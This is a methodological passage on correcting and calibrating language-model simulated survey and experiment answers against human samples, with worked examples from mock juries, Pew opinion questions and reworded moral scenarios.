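Design-based supervised learning starts from the model's average and subtracts the error found in the human sample. It weights the model's error for each person by the inverse of the probability that the researcher selected them. If a researcher interviews one rural resident in 10 and one city resident in 50, the error for each city resident counts five times as much as the error for each rural resident. When everyone has the same chance of selection, the result for an average is the same as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1.

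Plug-in bias correction uses the human sample to model the language model's error. The researcher might find that the language model overstates support by 25 points among young people and 10 points among older ones, subtract each group's error from its simulated answers, and average the results. This is valid only if the model of the error is accurate, which is hard to ensure with few human answers. In a related version, the researcher fits a line that predicts real answers from simulated ones and applies it to the simulated answers for the *N* people. For an average, this equals the prediction-powered estimate with λ set to the slope of the line.

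Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning correct a population estimate without changing the simulated people. A lawyer who corrects a conviction rate this way still has the same biased simulated jurors, and has no new reason to trust their answers to a follow-up question.

### Treatment effects

Substituting simulated answers for human ones without correction is especially risky in experiments, because the error in a comparison can be large even when the average error is small. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate biased by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

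The researcher has to correct each condition of an experiment separately. Mozer shows why a single correction for the whole study fails. Suppose a model overstates support by 10 points among people who read a message and by 4 points among people who did not. The average error is 7 points, and subtracting 7 from both groups leaves the estimated effect 6 points too large. Collecting more human answers would make the estimate of the average error more precise, but it would not reduce the 6-point error in the effect.

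The same would happen with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings in the confession study by Harrington and Stillwell, where nearly all the error was in the two versions with a missing name. A single correction would leave the estimated effect of removing the name about 4 points off on a 0-to-10 scale.

When each condition is corrected separately, the variance of the estimated effect is the sum of σ*Y*²(1 − ρ²)/*n* over the two conditions. Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and human answers across people within a condition. A model can rank treatments well, as GPT-4 did across survey experiments, and still barely predict which people in one condition will agree.

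*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) is the best-known application. It treats human participants as the gold standard and the model's predictions as potentially informative observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between simulated and human decisions.

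The design can also be used to decide how to split a budget between human and simulated answers. Suppose a human answer costs $5, a simulated one costs one cent and ρ is 0.35. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest with about eight simulated answers per human answer, including the one that simulates the same participant. A budget of $1,000 then buys the precision of about 220 human answers, compared with 200 if it were all spent on people. Generating millions of simulated answers would waste money, since most of the uncertainty comes from the part of people's answers that the model can't predict.

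Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive estimators for experiments that stay unbiased even in small samples if the study meets certain design conditions. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), includes seven estimators and helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions. Some of the estimators use the difference between a model's predictions for the same person under the two conditions, which can be computed even though each participant in most experiments sees only one condition.

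Hullman and colleagues give three reasons for the modest gains so far. Models predict people imperfectly, the methods do not yet use all the information in the data, and people are hard to predict because many lack settled views and answer the same question differently on another day. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has enough human answers for a stable correction would be just as happy with those answers alone. For many studies, the researcher probably would be. A gain of 5% to 10% is worth the trouble mainly when human answers are expensive or the survey is very large.

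### Small groups, and a mock-jury example

A correction that works for the whole population can be wrong for a group within it. Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction for the diet survey to seven groups. The error fell in six of them, for example from 13.9% to 8.7% among men. Among women, about half the sample, it rose from 4.6% to 7.3% because the model's error for them differed from its average error.

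To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose a lawyer asks 200 mock jurors whether they would convict based on a summary of the evidence. Of the jurors, 180 are 30 or older and 20 are younger, the same proportions as in the jury pool. A model then answers for the same 200 people and for 10,000 others.

| | Older jurors (180) | Younger jurors (20) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real jurors who would convict | 50% | 30% | 48% |
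| Simulated conviction rate, same people | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Simulated conviction rate, 10,000 others | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Estimate after the overall correction | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Estimate after a separate correction | 50% | 30% | 48% |

The overall correction subtracts 12 percentage points from every simulated rate. This gives the right overall rate but makes younger jurors look as likely to convict as everyone else, when only 30% of the younger jurors interviewed would convict. A lawyer using the corrected rates to choose jurors would miss this difference, which is the most useful fact in the data. Interviewing 2,000 people instead of 200 would not help if the lawyer still applied one correction to everyone.

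A separate correction for younger jurors removes the bias, but it rests on only 20 people. The 95% margin of error on the group's 30% estimate is about 20 points. If the model's correlation with real answers within this group is 0.35, the 20 people give about as much precision as 23 would without the model, and the margin shrinks by about a point. The sample shows a 20-point gap between younger and older jurors, with a margin of 21 points without the model and 20 with it. The 10,000 simulated jurors barely help because the number of young people who gave real answers limits the precision.

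Reducing the margin of error for younger jurors to 10 points would require interviewing about 81 young people without the model and 71 with it. The lawyer therefore has to plan the human sample around the smallest group that matters. With the same budget, the lawyer could interview 100 younger and 100 older jurors and weight their answers to match the jury pool. Before any gain from the model, the margin for younger jurors would fall from 20 points to 9, while the margin for the overall conviction rate would rise from 7 points to 9.

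## Using simulated answers where no human has been asked

All these corrections need human answers to the question under study. A regulator drafting a new warning label, or a lawyer testing an unusual argument, may have only people's past answers to other questions. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) work out from those past answers how many simulated answers to the new question a researcher can safely use.

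### How many simulated answers to count

Suppose 50% of people would say yes to a question, while the model says yes 58% of the time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 0.5 / √*k* on either side of the simulated average, where *k* is the number of simulated answers. If the average sits at exactly 58%, the interval contains the true figure only when

1.96 × 0.5 / √*k* ≥ error, which means *k* ≤ (0.98 / error)².

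An error of 8 points allows about 150 simulated answers, and an error of 3 points allows about 1,070. The interval around the model's results should be no narrower than one based on that many real respondents.

| Simulated answers | Interval around the model's 58% | Contains the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44–72% | Yes |
| 150 | 50–66% | Only just |
| 1,070 | 55–61% | No |
| 10,000 | 57–59% | No |

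Past 150 answers, the interval only closes in further on the model's wrong figure, as in Hou and Wang's example.

Bang and colleagues calculate the equivalent human sample size differently. For the same 8-point error, their formula gives 39 respondents instead of 150, because it compares the model's error with the typical error of a human sample rather than the sample's 95% margin of error. The two kinds of figure shouldn't go in the same table.

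Nobody knows the model's error on a question that no one has answered. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate a safe *k* from old questions.

1. Collect old questions similar to the new one, each with its human average.
2. Have the model answer every old question many times, using profiles drawn from the same population.
3. For *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, build an interval for each old question from its first *k* simulated answers, and count how often the interval misses the human average.
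4. Keep the largest *k* reached before the share of misses first goes above 2.5%.
5. Ask the model the new question *k* times and report that interval.

The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages are themselves estimates. If a simulated interval lies entirely above the truth, the human average falls below the truth about half the time, so the interval misses the human average too. In the other half, the human average may land inside the interval, and the miss is not counted. The observed miss rate can therefore be as low as half the real one.

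The method also widens every interval. In the example, 150 answers would give an interval containing 50% only about half the time, because the simulated average varies randomly. An ordinary interval around a biased average can't reach 95% coverage at any sample size, since random variation alone makes 5% of intervals miss. Huang and colleagues built each interval in their experiments roughly as if it were based on half as many answers, so they also halved *k* to get the model's worth.

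The number of human respondents a language model is worth can be illustrated with a call centre staffed by a hidden group of real people, drawn at random from the population. Each query reaches one of them. Endless queries would reveal the group's average exactly, but they would never add anyone to the group.

### The guarantee and the results

If the old and new questions are independent random draws from the same pool, and human averages are equally likely to fall above or below the truth, the interval for the new question contains the truth with probability of at least

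0.95 − √(2/*m*),

where *m* is the number of old questions. This holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model simply gets a small *k* and a wide interval. The promise is fairly weak with few questions, however. It is 75% for 50 old questions, 86% for 231, and still only about 90% for 1,000.

Performance in tests was better than this minimum. Huang and colleagues took 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys and 412 maths questions that pupils had answered on a teaching website. They chose *k* on three-fifths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The miss rates were close to or below the targets for all eight models.

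On the opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were as informative as answers from about 58 people. DeepSeek-V3 ranked second and GPT-3.5 Turbo third, ahead of GPT-5 mini, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was the oldest of the eight models. On school maths, every model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 people or fewer. The prompts described a pupil, such as an 11-year-old, and asked whether the pupil could solve the problem, which is a different skill from solving it.

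These numbers are less useful than they sound, because the experiments used a type of interval that has to be very wide to stay valid in small samples. With the paper's settings, a worth of 58 people corresponds to 116 simulated answers and an interval of at least ±0.36 on an opinion scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary interval from 58 real people would typically be about ±0.15. In the maths test, a worth of 20 people gives an interval of at least ±52 percentage points, which rules out very little.

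### When the new question is unlike the old ones

The method depends mostly on the assumption that old and new questions come from the same pool. In the opinion test, Huang and colleagues partly made the questions similar by how they selected them. They would have preferred a single topic, but every topic had fewer than 200 questions, so they pooled the topics. They kept questions with five ordered options, picked the 400 whose wording was closest to the average on a numerical measure of meaning, and then removed 15 with faulty options. Splitting this set at random guarantees that the test questions resemble the others. The results show that the method works when the assumption holds, but they don't show how to tell whether it holds for a new question.

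Suppose a model is typically 3 points off on a researcher's old questions about health, so the researcher bases the interval for a new question about guns on 1,070 simulated answers. If the model is 8 points off on guns, the interval runs from 55% to 61% and misses the true figure of 50%. Such a difference between topics is quite possible, since in the fine-tuning test by Suh and colleagues, the trained model's error was almost three times as large on guns as on trust in science.

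Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across questions. If 5% of a survey's questions are about guns, a method that misses all of them and no others still has 95% coverage. Choosing *k* with one whole topic left out, then checking the intervals on that topic, would be a tougher test than a random split.

A researcher can sometimes make the assumption true by design. Hullman and colleagues describe an approach by Manning and Horton that starts by listing every scenario of interest. For example, a regulator considering four wordings of a warning, five sizes and six products has 120 possible labels. People rate 30 labels picked at random. The regulator uses 15 of these to choose a prompt and the other 15 to estimate the model's error across all 120. This estimate is valid even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but it doesn't apply to labels outside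 the list.

In experiments on new topics, a model may also find effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A model with both rates would find an effect about as often when the human study had found none as when it had found one, so a researcher could learn almost nothing from its results. Some of the human studies were probably too small to detect a real effect, so the 83% may overstate the problem. The replication rate fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

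### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

In 2025, researchers tested whether models that match people's answers on familiar items also match them on new ones. They took 30 moral scenarios on which earlier work had found that GPT-3.5's ratings matched people's, and changed a few words in each to give it a very different meaning. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became a campaign to release "rightfully" convicted ones. Four models rated both sets of scenarios, and 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded ones, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

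| Source of the ratings | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. Although Centaur was trained on human choices, it did no better than the Llama model it was built on.

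The drop in correlation somewhat exaggerates the models' failure, because rewording moved most of the human averages toward the middle of the scale, and correlations are usually lower when the values being predicted are closer together. But some people presumably misread "into" as "across", since helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection got an average rating of +1.76. If they had read carefully, the human ratings would have changed even more and the models would look worse.

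The four models kept their answers when the meaning changed. Critics reply that this weakness may shrink with scale, because larger and newer models are generally less sensitive to changes in wording and formatting. That only partly answers the objection, because robustness tests check that a model's answer stays the same when the meaning does. A better reply is that all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a frontier model would very probably detect the word "rightfully". It is much less certain that its rating would then move as far as people's did.

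A model that matches people on one question about a scenario may not match them on another question about the same scenario. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people's and five models' judgements of whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced some of the overall patterns in people's judgements, but they judged the disclosures more prosocial and less hostile than people did. A lawyer who checked only that simulated jurors' verdicts matched real ones could still be misled about real jurors' reasons.

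### Studies the model has already seen

The 0.97 to 0.99 correlations on the original scenarios may be partly due to memorization, since the scenarios, or text close to them, could have been in the training data. Any validation that uses a published study could have the same problem. If a model has read that a certain message raises support by 6 points, its correct prediction of 6 points doesn't show how well it will predict the effect of an untested message. A validation therefore needs what Hullman and colleagues call "no training leakage", but few researchers check for it. Of 53 studies in a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared models with people on scenarios that were new to the models.

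One remedy is to use a model whose developer has published its training text, so that the researcher can search it. Developers of the largest commercial models usually disclose only the date their training text ends. Researchers using those models can instead test on human data collected after that date or never published, as Bang and colleagues did with their polls from late 2026. Recent data isn't always enough, because polling organisations often repeat the same question for decades, and a model that has memorised last year's result will do well on this year's if opinion has barely moved.

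Some researchers test directly whether a model has memorised published results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which used models to reanalyse published data, gave the model only a paper's reference and main claim and asked for the size of the effect. The test flagged a paper as possibly contaminated if the reply was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d*. It would also flag a lucky guess, and it would miss a model that has memorised only the direction of an effect, which is often what a simulation is meant to find.

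Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether their 37 models could reproduce the Lithuanian questionnaire. The models reproduced at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and how much they reproduced was unrelated to how well they simulated the employees. Memorized wording therefore doesn't explain why some models ranked above others. The test can't rule out that the models had learned published findings about the same scales in other languages.

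A model can also work out a study's purpose from the instructions, even if it hasn't seen the study before. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave six frontier models the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked them the purpose of each one. The models were right 65.2% of the time. Collecting fresh human data doesn't remove this problem, but showing each simulated subject only one version of a case, as Arbel does, reduces it. Real participants sometimes guess a study's purpose too.

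### Checks that need no human answers

Neumann and colleagues propose three inexpensive checks for researchers deciding whether to pay for a human sample. They tried the checks on a task from fact-checking, in which models rated how harmful 160 claims would be to particular groups, answering as a man, a woman or a neutral rater. People's ratings of the same claims were available for comparison.

The first check is **logical consistency**. If simulated women rate a claim 4 and simulated men rate it 3, a simulated average person should rate it between 3 and 4. Neumann and colleagues tried four wordings of the neutral prompt on four divisive topics with four models. Only 13 of the 64 combinations passed, and Mistral Large failed all 16 of its combinations.

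Part of this failure rate probably comes from flattening, the problem of a model's simulated groups being too alike. If its simulated men and women differ by only 0.1 points, a neutral answer will fall outside that range unless it is almost identical to both.

The second check is **stability**, meaning that the same prompt should give similar ratings after a minor update to the model. Neumann and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released between June 2023 and January 2024. Between the first two, simulated men's ratings of claims about abortion shifted by 1.25 points, while simulated women's hardly changed. Ratings of control claims such as "A circle is round" also showed small but significant shifts.

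The third is **agreement with expectations**. Men and women should agree about whether "A circle is round" is harmful, and earlier surveys suggest they should differ on claims about abortion. The table shows the simulated gap between men and women, with an asterisk where it is statistically significant.

| Model | Gap on control claims (none expected) | Gap on abortion claims (expected) |
|---|---|---|
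| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 0.25* | 2.09* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.20* | 1.09* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.38* | 1.27* |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Titan Text Premier | 0.19* | 0.30* |

No model met both expectations. The GPT-3.5 versions produced a disagreement about circles where none was expected, and GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large did not produce the expected one about abortion. Amazon's Titan showed a small gap on both topics.

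The human ratings mostly confirmed these warnings. All three GPT-3.5 versions exaggerated the gender gap on claims about entertainment by 0.49 to 0.84 points. GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral Large and Titan understated the gap on abortion by 0.65 to 0.89 points. The third check had pointed to the right kind of error before anyone looked at the human data, which is good evidence for using it as a first filter.

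Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A model that gave every persona the same steady answer would pass the first two. The third can reward stereotypes, because a model that exaggerates a well-known difference can pass as easily as an accurate one. It could also count against a model that correctly captured something surprising about a group. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but repeating the checks takes only a few hundred prompts.

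### Repeating the calibration after an update

Each sample size that Huang and colleagues calculate applies to one model with one prompt. If the provider changes the model, the old sample size may be too large. In Neumann and colleagues' tests, the simulated gender gap on abortion claims roughly halved between June and November 2023, although the model's name and the prompt stayed the same. If an update raises a model's typical error from 3 points to 8, a researcher who still counts 1,070 answers will report confidence intervals that usually miss the true value.

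Asking for a specific dated model version helps until the provider withdraws it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reran an earlier study of the advice that OpenAI's models give on the trolley problem, where a person can sacrifice one life to save several. OpenAI had since retired one of the models, o1-mini, so the new study used its closest successor, o3-mini. Prompt wording needs the same care. In that study, rewording the question, for instance by describing the dilemma or swapping "Yes or No" for "No or Yes", shifted the answers by 69 to 100 percentage points.

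Recalibrating for a new model version usually doesn't require new human respondents. The researcher keeps the human answers to the old questions and has the new version answer the same questions. With 385 questions and 300 simulated answers to each, that is 115,500 short replies, which would cost about $1,150 at one cent each.

However, human answers become less useful for recalibration over time. Opinions change, and the next model may have trained on any answers that are public. If it has, its error on the old questions would fall while its error on new ones stayed the same, and the recalibration would approve far too many simulated answers. Claude Fable 5.2's inflated score on old questions from the General Social Survey shows how large this effect can be. A researcher who recalibrates regularly therefore needs to keep some human answers unpublished and add a few newly asked questions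 each time.
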